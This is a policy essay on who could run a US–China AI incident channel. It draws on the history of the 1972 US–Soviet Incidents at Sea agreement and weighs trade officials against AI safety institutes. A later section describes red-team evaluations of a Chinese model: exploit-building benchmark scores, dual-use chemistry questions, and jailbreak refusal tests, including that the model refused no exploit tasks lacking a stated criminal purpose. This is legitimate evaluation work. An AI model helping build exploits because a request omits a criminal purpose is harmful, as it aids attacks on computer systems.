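# Who could run a US–China AI risk channel that survives political crises

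## How navies ran the Incidents at Sea agreement

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a line by which either government can warn the other of a serious incident involving artificial intelligence (AI). The White House announced the channel in a fact sheet on Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit, along with regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing the AI Dialogue. The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kinds of notice the two sides would give each other. As of 17 November 2026, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according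 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). President Donald Trump and Xi met again that week in Shenzhen. The AI agreement that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described afterwards was about keeping humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

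The choice of staff matters because governments tend to cut contacts when relations are bad, which is when a warning line is most useful. At least one such line between hostile governments lasted. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) set rules for American and Soviet warships and military aircraft operating near each other. The two navies kept meeting under it through the tense last decade of the Cold War, including at times when, as the naval historian David Winkler wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023, Washington and Moscow had suspended all other contacts between their armed forces. A common explanation is that naval officers, not career diplomats, managed it on both sides. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) gives this as part of the reason for the agreement's success, but a navy museum is not a neutral source, so the explanation needs checking against what the navies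 did.

A channel is insulated if it can keep operating when the wider relationship between the two governments breaks down. Its owner is the body that staffs it, sets its agenda, answers for its side's conduct and has its own reasons to keep it going. A duty officer who only passes messages upward is not an owner. An owner also needs a counterpart, a body on the other side that does the same job with comparable authority. The US Navy and the Soviet Navy owned INCSEA and were each other's counterparts.

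### Collisions, mock attacks and two rounds of talks

American and Soviet forces had interfered with each other since the 1950s, at first mostly in the air. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, recounts that American aircraft flew along Soviet territory, and sometimes inside it, to detect Soviet radars. Each side shot down the other's aircraft, and more than a hundred airmen died. Satellites took over much of the radar detection from 1960, and the confrontations moved to sea. An American submarine had just fired a ballistic missile from underwater, and the Soviet Union responded by building up its navy, beginning with intelligence ships that looked like trawlers. These ships manoeuvred aggressively around American vessels, both to harass them and to get a better look at the aircraft carriers. There were collisions, but the trawlers were unarmed and could do little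 to escalate them.

By the second half of the 1960s the Soviet fleet had grown enough to operate in the same waters as the American fleet, and in 1967 ships from the two sides scraped hulls in the Sea of Japan in what amounted to games of chicken. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the agreement lists aircraft passing close to one another, ships bumping, and threatening movements by both ships and aircraft. These movements included mock attacks, in which a pilot flies at a ship as if to bomb it, or a crew trains its guns on a target without firing. The captain of the targeted ship has very little time to work out whether the attack is real. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018 that American rules of engagement oblige a commander to act in self-defence against demonstrated hostile intent, and that intent is hard to gauge in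 the heat of the moment.

The State Department first proposed talks on safety at sea to the Soviet Foreign Ministry in 1968, but the ministry did not accept until November 1970. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. McKinney reports that the Soviets welcomed the negotiations, apparently because they feared that one of their own young, inexperienced officers might rashly provoke a confrontation between the superpowers.

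Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed of the talks (two sessions of nine days each) to the fact that naval staffs were holding a practical discussion out of the political limelight. This is true but incomplete, since McKinney also describes laborious preparation between departments in Washington beforehand, and a summit set the deadline. In the week of the Moscow round, the two governments announced that President Richard Nixon would visit the Soviet Union the following May. Herbert Okun, deputy head of the American delegation, saw at once what this meant for the agreement, and Winkler quotes him as saying that "leaders want to sign agreements at summits." The navies could work out the terms between themselves, but they would probably have waited longer for a signature without the summit.

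Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral of the Fleet Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Warner was the civilian head of a military department, while Gorshkov was a career officer who had directed the Soviet naval build-up that led to many of the encounters. But each represented a navy whose behaviour the agreement was supposed to change.

### What the rules required

The rules are short and practical. As the Federation of American Scientists summarises them, ships must take steps to avoid collision, must not interfere with the other side's formations, and must avoid manoeuvring in heavily used sea lanes. A ship watching another must stay far enough away not to embarrass or endanger it. Ships must use accepted international signals when manoeuvring close together and tell nearby vessels when submarines are exercising. They may not simulate attacks on the other side's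 ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must approach with the greatest caution and may not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. Each side also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Much of the danger had come from captains guessing what other ships would do, so in the first year the two navies added a system of special signals that let captains announce their next move.

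The rules set no fixed distances between a ship and whatever is approaching it. The Soviet side wanted such limits, but the US Navy refused and insisted on general standards of conduct in line with the ordinary rules for preventing collisions. According to Moss, the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, on the promise that the two sides could return to the question later. They never settled it, and in 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, was still complaining that the text specified no distance of approach.

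This gap probably made naval ownership more important. Anyone with a radar plot could have determined who broke a 500-metre rule, so a foreign ministry could have handled the disputes. Judging whether a ship showed "the greatest caution and prudence" takes people who know prudent ship-handling and can argue about a particular turn or approach without needing the situation explained.

The first annual review, in Washington in May 1973, extended the protection to civilian shipping. In a protocol of 22 May, each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation, had told his team that they were not on an intelligence mission and were to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets." He told them to listen as much as they talked and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. Winkler quotes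 these instructions at length in *Trust Began with a Lie*.

The title of Winkler's article comes from what happened next. The Soviet delegation's luggage had missed its connection in New York. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel told him, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast and spent the rest of the visit telling people that Weinel was an honest man. A year later he met Weinel off the plane in Moscow, with a reception party checking their watches, and had the American bags delivered in about four minutes. This is only an anecdote, but it could not have happened unless the two men expected to see each other again.

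### One complaint, from the ship to the review

Two procedures gave the navies a working channel for applying these rules. The navies exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés, the officers each navy posts to its country's embassy in the other's capital, and delegations met once a year to review how the agreement was working. According to McKinney, Winkler considers both procedures essential to the agreement's durability and stresses that the attaché route bypassed foreign affairs personnel.

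USS *Harlan County*'s 1980 deployment shows how the procedure worked when relations were poor. That spring, a few months after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the tank landing ship to the Barents Sea to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises. By the American count, Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April, according to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. Navy officials in Washington complained to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

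The next step was the annual review, due to open in Moscow on 12 May, but it nearly did not happen. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the Chief of Naval Operations and the navy's most senior officer, considered postponing it. Civilian officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense had already considered delaying it because of Afghanistan, or moving it to neutral ground such as Vienna. On 29 April Vice Admiral S. R. Foley wrote to ask them to approve a ninety-day postponement if Hayward wanted one.

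The approval never came. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued that if the Americans put off the meeting, the Soviets could claim a breach and insist on renegotiating the agreement. He also pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the US Navy had eight to raise. His argument prevailed. Two weeks after Foley's letter, and about a month after the incident in the Barents Sea, the delegation was in Moscow discussing *Harlan County*.

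Winkler does not record the Soviet answer in this instance, but Soviet officers could be candid at the reviews. Peter Schoette, an American foreign service officer who sat in on two of them in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and say that the man would be punished. Schoette called it "an unheard of event in the history of arms control dialogues." Winkler attributes this candor to privacy. The Chief of Naval Operations' staff stamped papers for the review FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY, which meant they could be shared with the Soviets but not the public. Before 1972, American newspapers and *Pravda* had carried accusatory headlines about encounters between the two navies. An admiral who concedes a fault in a closed room loses very little, but Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would do the same today, when the video is already on social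 media.

### The reviews in bad years

The Americans went to Moscow in May 1980 but showed their displeasure over the invasion of Afghanistan by declining the customary lavish outings beyond the capital. They limited the socializing to a dinner given by the Soviet navy's vice chief and a return reception at the ambassador's. Their hosts were annoyed. Winkler reports that the Soviet delegates kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan, a remark he attributes to their service's parochialism. That parochialism was useful, because officers who saw the war as the army's business had no reason to let it disrupt the talks.

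Under President Ronald Reagan, the hospitality shrank further, to what Winkler calls the "saltines and seltzer" format. Visiting Soviet officers had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 the Americans took them to the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in the Virginia suburbs. In 1982 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger forbade his delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow. The talks themselves stayed cordial through 1983. That summer, Navy Secretary John Lehman told a news conference that when some form of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, his side raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped." He said the Americans had also changed their procedures after the Soviets objected to how American fighters joined up on their bombers. Lehman had every reason to speak well of his own service's agreement, but as navy secretary in 1983 he is unlikely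 to have invented an admission that his pilots changed their habits in response to a Soviet complaint.

The most severe test at sea came a few weeks later. On 1 September 1983 the Soviets shot down KAL 007, a Korean airliner, west of Sakhalin, and the Soviet Navy then tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery ships. The United States protested through the agreement's channel. Foley, who had asked for permission to postpone the 1980 review, now commanded the Pacific Fleet. He summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out," and said that the Soviets stopped. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found them conciliatory at the 1984 review and open about what their ships had done.

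The Soviet Navy may have taken this trouble for political reasons. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought his own side saw the agreement as a technical arrangement, while the Soviet Navy saw it as a political one. Dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. If Melanson was right, Soviet admirals had a reason to value the channel that did not depend on how many collisions it prevented. But this is an American's guess about Soviet motives, as is nearly everything known on the point. McKinney's main criticism of Winkler's history is that it uses virtually no Russian sources, which leaves open whether Soviet officers shared the American view of who was usually at fault.

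The channel stopped for a time in 1985. On 24 March a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson of the US Army, and that year's review did not take place on schedule. Accounts differ on who called it off. Winkler, in a note to his 2023 article, says that Weinberger postponed the May meeting until November. *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, a June 1985 editorial in the Los Angeles Times, says the Soviets withdrew after hearing that Weinberger had ordered the talks to be strictly business, with no social events. It adds that he acted over the navy's protests and without consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

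The editorial is probably the better guide to the sequence, because it appeared about two weeks after the talks should have begun and faults both governments, while Winkler was summarizing the affair in one sentence nearly forty years later. The two versions are also compatible if Weinberger set a condition, the Soviets refused to come on those terms, and the meeting slipped to November. It is less clear why the Soviets refused in 1985 after accepting limited hospitality in earlier years. Perhaps the difference was that they were still given a dinner in 1980. In both versions, the trouble started with a cabinet member who was angry about an army matter. Having the navies run the channel kept it out of diplomats' disputes, but could not protect the US Navy from interference by its own superior, the defense secretary.

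The last Cold War test fell outside the agreement, because INCSEA applied only on the high seas. In early 1988 the Reagan administration sent two warships through waters just off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets a foreign ship cross another country's territorial sea if it does no harm there. Soviet ships rammed both. At the review that summer a Soviet admiral called such operations unnecessarily provocative. The American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed with him and afterwards recommended that the United States back off, which it did. At a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989, the Soviets acknowledged the right of passage, and the Americans acknowledged that they no longer needed to demonstrate it provocatively. The naval officers had no authority to settle this question of law and policy, but at the review they could find out that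 they agreed, and Mustin could report that to people who had the authority.

The agreement remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved, and other governments copied it. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* counts twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow. Moss mentions later breaks of several years in the meetings, and says Congress restricted military cooperation with Russia after its intervention in Ukraine. American and Russian officers met in Newport in July 2017 and in Moscow a year later, for what the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) calls a professional discussion. The U.S. Navy says the pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020.

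Meanwhile, Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic in April 2016, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea. A channel can therefore survive even when the conduct it governs deteriorates. Survival would be the first requirement for an AI incident channel, but not the only one.

### Six conditions of ownership

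The histories of INCSEA do not set out what makes a good owner. The six conditions below are inferred from the episodes above, and another reader might draw up a different list. One case also cannot prove that naval ownership made the agreement last. The stakes were low, because the agreement left each side's weapons and force levels alone and took little to maintain. Its visibility was low too, because the arms control treaties signed at the same summit overshadowed it and a politician had little to gain by cancelling it. Either of these might have kept it going under other management, and in 1980, when the navy's own chief was wavering, a lawyer's reading of the text saved the review.

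1. A true counterpart. Weinel and Alekseyev did much the same job, knew the same trade and could each commit a navy to something. Matching titles mattered less than matching authority, as the signatures of Warner and Gorshkov suggest. An American body whose Chinese opposite number can only take notes would fail this condition, however able its staff.

2. A danger shared by the owner's own people. The sailors in a collision belong to the navy that runs the channel. That gave both navies a reason to keep talking that did not depend on liking each other or on the state of relations between their governments. The Soviet fear of rash young officers belongs here too, since an owner may have as much to fear from its own side's mistakes as from the other's.

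3. Command over the conduct complained of. When the Americans protested in 1983, the protest reached an organisation that could order its ships to stop. The admiral who promised to punish a pilot was in a position to do it. A body that has to pass the complaint to someone else, and then persuade them, is running a post office. The Crimean affair marks the limit of this condition even for navies: the passages were government policy, and Mustin could only recommend.

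4. First-hand knowledge of incidents. Each navy had witnesses on the spot, and usually both did, because it takes two ships to have a near miss. Neither had to rely on the other's word for what had happened, and neither gave away much by discussing an event that the other had watched. This may be the hardest condition to carry over to AI, which so far produces few encounters of that kind.

5. Regular private contact. The annual meeting gave complaints a date and a place, which is why Cifrino could argue that it would be foolish to skip it just when there was most to complain about. Privacy made it possible to admit fault. The two belong together, because a private line that nobody uses between crises builds no acquaintance, and a regular meeting in front of cameras tends to produce speeches.

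6. A mandate from national leaders. Warner signed on behalf of the president and Gorshkov on behalf of the Soviet premier. Winkler thinks this is a large part of the difference between INCSEA and the maritime safety agreement of 1998 between the American and Chinese defence ministries, which Beijing has found easier to interrupt. The condition sits a little awkwardly with the idea that the channel lasted because politicians left it alone. It seems to have needed their authority at the start and their inattention afterwards, and in 1985, when a defence secretary did pay attention, the presidential signature was not enough to get the meeting held on time.

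## The case for Treasury, trade negotiators and diplomats

American and Soviet leaders had to authorize INCSEA before their navies could run it. The AI incident channel already has the authorization of the American and Chinese leaders. Treasury Secretary Bessent and his negotiators obtained it with Vice Premier He Lifeng's trade team, so these officials are the obvious candidates to run the channel. Diplomats also have a claim because they took part in the first official talks on AI in 2024.

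### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Those first talks were held in Geneva in May 2024. Two technology officials led the American delegation: a senior director of the White House's National Security Council and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies that would have a say in a US–China AI dialogue, notes that neither government put its arms control specialists in charge. Later that year the two presidents affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but neither the Geneva channel nor the envoy's post outlasted the Biden administration.

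Asia Society blames the staffing, because generalists ran the channel and no institution with technical knowledge of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) or authority over them took part. That may be right, but an incoming president might have dropped his predecessor's talks no matter who had run them.

Official contact on AI resumed through the trade negotiations. In May 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named the negotiators who would continue the talks: He for China, and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States. When Trump visited Xi in Beijing a year later, the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists considered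 the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. According to Asia Times, Reuters reported on 21 July 2026 that the two governments were planning official AI talks.

The talks took place on 20 September, during trade consultations in New York just before Xi's state visit. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the two trade teams discussed AI during their economic talks. Berkowitz reported that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel. Stan reported that the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

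China's Commerce Ministry called the November talks the first US–China dialogue on AI, according to a state television headline carried with Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on what the talks would cover. The foreign ministry had already called the Geneva talks the "first meeting". The Commerce Ministry may have meant only the first within the trade talks, but it does not seem to have thought of itself as continuing the foreign ministry's work.

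### The September texts and what followed

The White House set out the leaders' agreement in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on 25 September. The Chinese government set it out in a list of outcomes, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) printed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both documents, which are nearly identical and do not name an official or an agency.

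The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. In the American text the two countries "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese text they agree to establish it. Washington promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, and Beijing promised it "in" November. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", which does not appear in the Chinese list. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, so both governments presumably count the New York talks as the previous one.

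The order of the Chinese list is a better guide to who owns the AI channel. The fifth item endorses the trade consultations and the Board of Trade, a new body for negotiating tariff cuts. The seventh item covers the AI dialogue and the incident channel. A separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication follows the eighth. On paper, then, the AI channel is not part of the trade mechanism or under the armed forces, although trade officials negotiated it.

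On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. If the foreign ministry ran the dialogue, it probably would not have sent the reporter to another department, although spokespeople often deflect questions.

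Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

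Trump and Xi met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety but does not explain what these are. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks after the meeting does not mention who would staff the incident channel.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described it as due that month. The two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. If so, the dialogue still has no working level of its own.

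### What senior officials can do that others cannot

Suppose the Chinese government warns Washington that criminals are using a Chinese model to break into American power companies. Someone has to decide whether to believe the warning, then get intelligence agencies, cyber defenders and private firms to act on it within hours. Asia Society finds no American agency that could do all of this. The National Security Agency (NSA) has classified cyber expertise, the Commerce Department has the government's model testers, the State Department has the diplomats, and the White House's cyber director has been trying to take the lead on frontier models. These bodies compete. A cabinet member with the president's confidence, unlike the head of a testing laboratory, can at least summon them all to the same meeting.

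Bessent has that confidence. The president gave him authority over the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue, and Bessent has a long-standing interest in the technology. His counterpart, He Lifeng, belongs to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so officials, and oversees finance as well as trade talks with the United States. The New York consultations were the eighth round by China's count. Each man has had well over a year to learn when the other is bluffing, so each can judge a warning from the other more easily than one from a stranger.

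Their teams also have reasons to keep meeting when there is no AI incident to discuss. The Board of Trade began work in the week of Xi's visit, and Bessent has described a similar Board of Investment. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the working groups agreed on at the summit could help keep disputes from escalating. INCSEA held an annual review so that its parties would meet even without an incident. An AI channel attached to the economic talks could meet on the same schedule.

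Finance officials may even share a danger, as the two navies did. A model that could find and exploit flaws in banking software would threaten payment systems in both countries, and finance ministries and central banks would have to deal with the consequences. Asia Society expects Treasury's role to be most important where AI security touches financial stability and cyber defence. But this argument gives Treasury little stake in other AI risks, such as a model that helps somebody design a pathogen.

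There is a modest precedent for this kind of crisis contact. The US Treasury and China's central bank have had a Financial Working Group since 2023, and in 2024 they exchanged lists of officials to contact in a period of financial stress. This shows that finance officials from the two countries can agree in advance on whom to call, but not that anyone would answer in a political crisis, because the lists have not been used in any publicly known emergency. Central bankers and finance officials also understand bank runs without help from other departments, while an AI channel under Treasury would need outside expertise.

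### The ministries behind the Chinese negotiators

He could not keep a promise about AI incidents without the cooperation of many other bodies. The table follows Asia Society's account of who does what.

| Chinese body | Its part in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Requires security assessments of large language models, clears AI services for release, and regulates algorithms and data |
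| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, investment and computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy |
| Ministry of Public Security | Network security and cybercrime |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and threats to the state |
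| People's Liberation Army | Military uses and military risks |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and other trade measures |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International talks on AI governance |

The foreign ministry can speak for China in AI talks, but it cannot make the other bodies on this list act. Asia Society attributes this to a lack of technical capacity, rank and budget. The ministry has no staff who could assess a particular model and relies on outside experts, notably at Tsinghua University. It ranks level with the other ministries and cannot give them orders, while the army answers to the party's Central Military Commission and has its own line to the top leadership. If a Chinese developer lost control of a model, the cyberspace regulator or the police would probably hear of it first. The foreign ministry would know only what they chose to pass on, and could not make them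 investigate further if Washington asked.

This is the best argument for preferring He's team to the diplomats who went to Geneva. A vice premier outranks a minister, and He has allies inside the National Development and Reform Commission, which has been gaining influence over AI policy. But his formal responsibilities are finance and trade. Ding Xuexiang, another vice premier, oversees technology policy, and Zhang Guoqing, a third, oversees industry. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commissions that oversee the cyberspace regulator and national security. Cai and Ding belong to the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party, and He does not. He would have to persuade them, or get Xi to instruct them.

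Bessent is in much the same position. The two men are counterparts in rank and in trade, but neither commands the agencies that would detect or stop an AI incident. If finance ministers had managed INCSEA, they would likewise have had to ask their navies to act.

### A small staff with other business

The September agreement already shows the strain. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet linked to Chinese state television, that time had been very short and that the two sides would take up the specifics in November. Those specifics are demanding because, by the same account, the two sides need to settle what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They also need to decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to.

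Tariff negotiators cannot answer these questions from their own knowledge. Asia Society notes that Treasury has not traditionally had a major role on AI in Washington, and expects that just coordinating the agencies that want to take part will stretch Bessent's small staff. Treasury could borrow specialists, most obviously from CAISI, the government's model-evaluation body. That works well for a scheduled meeting, but less well when someone takes a call at three in the morning and has to decide whether a vague message about an "autonomous system" is worth waking the NSA for.

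Continuity is a second weakness. INCSEA spanned five US presidencies before the Soviet Union dissolved, and the US Navy was involved throughout. Bessent's role in AI comes from his own interest in the subject and his standing with Trump, and the next Treasury secretary may have neither. Posts can also fall vacant between elections. David Sacks stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March 2026, and Asia Society was still discussing possible successors after the executive order on AI that June. The Chinese Communist Party will choose a new leadership at its 2027 congress, and He Lifeng may not keep his portfolio. A permanent office inside Treasury, with its own staff and a written mandate, would reduce this risk, but neither government has announced one.

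The most serious objection is that trade negotiators would have reason to be less than candid. Soviet admirals could admit a pilot's fault, but Bessent and He negotiate against each other. If He reported that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, he would give the American side an argument for tighter limits on China's access to chips. An American admission would likewise help He rebut Washington the next time it claimed that its companies were the responsible ones. Either man would have good reason to delay or soften a warning, and an incident channel is of little use if warnings arrive late and vague.

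Housing the channel in the trade talks also gives both sides something to withhold. If a government suspends the talks to protest a tariff, the AI channel may stop too, even if nobody intended that. Supporters could answer that both leaders want to preserve trade more than any other part of the relationship, so they would protect a channel attached to it. This is a fair point when negotiations are going well, but the protection is weakest when they are going badly, and a warning line has to work then too.

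### The chip restrictions of November 2026

The week of the Shenzhen summit was a first, mild test. On Monday 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. The same day, a reporter asked Mao Ning whether an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries would affect the summit. Mao criticised closed and exclusive circles but said the two sides remained in contact about the leaders' meeting, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Three days later Trump and Xi met as planned and discussed AI.

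This counts in favour of political ownership. The new restrictions affected the technology the dialogue is about. Beijing could easily have responded by cancelling the AI part of the agenda, but it did not, probably because the leaders had invested in the meeting and their economic officials had much other business to finish.

It doesn't show much more than that. Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit that week and had his own reasons not to spoil it. Relations were unusually friendly, although CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that the chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal could strain them. Nobody had been killed, unlike in 1985, when Major Nicholson was. The meeting that carried on was between presidents, which is not evidence that a duty officer's line would have carried on too.

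The episode also showed that Treasury controls little of what the American side does. The restrictions came from the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick, and Bessent had earlier said that his department and Lutnick differed on AI chips. After the summit he played down these differences, said that everyone was committed to the president's instructions, and defended the curbs. In the same television interview, which AsiaOne reported, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was entitled to say so and may well be right, but he was publicly describing Chinese AI as a threat while being the official who would take China's call about an AI accident.

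A harder test could come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the trade truce that expires in January, but AsiaOne reports that its fate will be decided in Miami. If the truce lapses, Bessent and He will be busy with retaliation, and the incident channel will depend on whether they still take each other's calls about anything else.

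## The case for AI safety institutes

Treasury would have to pass most AI warnings on to specialists in testing models, and AI safety institutes employ such specialists. These institutes are state or state-backed technical bodies that test what advanced models can do and how they behave, especially where they could cause serious harm. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work carries the older name. China has no single equivalent, but several Chinese institutions do similar testing.

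Evaluators in both countries do much the same job, so they could discuss it without negotiating a deal. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposed that the two governments start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. They could compare, for example, how they organize red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave. He thought this was now possible because Chinese researchers had begun to look for the same dangers. Shanghai AI Laboratory had built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, had called the results similar to his company's.

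In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that specialists from key agencies in both countries meet often and exchange methods. Neither side's safety measures would depend on a concession from the other, so a Chinese evaluator could adopt a better test described by an American without either country giving anything up. The specialists might also promise to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happened, which is close to an incident channel run by technicians. But MacCarthy and Schonander consider a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines too ambitious for now, and they want senior officials to attend the meetings as well.

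### From a vague danger to a score

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what the work involves. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run on their own machines. One danger was that it would help people break into computer systems. Nobody can measure that danger directly, so evaluators instead give the model tasks whose results can be checked.

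CAISI used ExploitBench, a public set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen markers track its progress, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code, and the score is the share of markers it reaches.

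Chemistry and biology rarely allow such a clean check, so experts write test questions instead. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, because the same procedure can make a useful or a harmful substance. The developers keep the test data private, since models trained on the test would get inflated scores. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly two thirds of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

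Evaluators most want to measure uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a person could already do. A model that recites a textbook adds little for someone who owns the textbook. American practice on measuring uplift is still unsettled. CAISI published draft guidance in November and invited comments until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

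The evaluators then have to set up the model fairly. CAISI reached the American models through cloud services, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it controlled. For the capability tests, it used versions of the leading American models without their external safety filters, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that its setup had not handicapped the Chinese model. Even omitting a set of instructions that Z.ai had supplied lowered scores on the mathematics tests by 5–10%.

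GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the ExploitBench markers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 41%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the public, reached 57%. In a later test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to NIST.

Finally, CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse 30 openly malicious requests, with and without jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to bypass a model's restrictions. It refused most of them either way. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks it was given, which involve the same kind of work without a stated criminal purpose.

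If a Chinese institute told CAISI that a new model could break into browsers, CAISI's staff would want to know which version the institute had tested and which filters were on. They would also ask what tools the model had, how long it could work, how many attempts it needed, and whether it could have seen the answers during training. Evaluators from the two institutes could argue over these details much as two naval officers might argue over whether a captain turned too late. A Treasury official could read the same questions from a card, but an evaluator would also notice an evasive answer.

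The same report contains a disagreement that evaluators could work on. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In its own test of rewriting programs in another language, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI has not published the test, so Z.ai cannot check the result. Evaluators who met regularly could at least establish whether they had measured the same thing.

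### CAISI's skills and its lack of power

Asia Society considers CAISI the US government's largest reservoir of expertise in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can only make recommendations and cannot stop a release.

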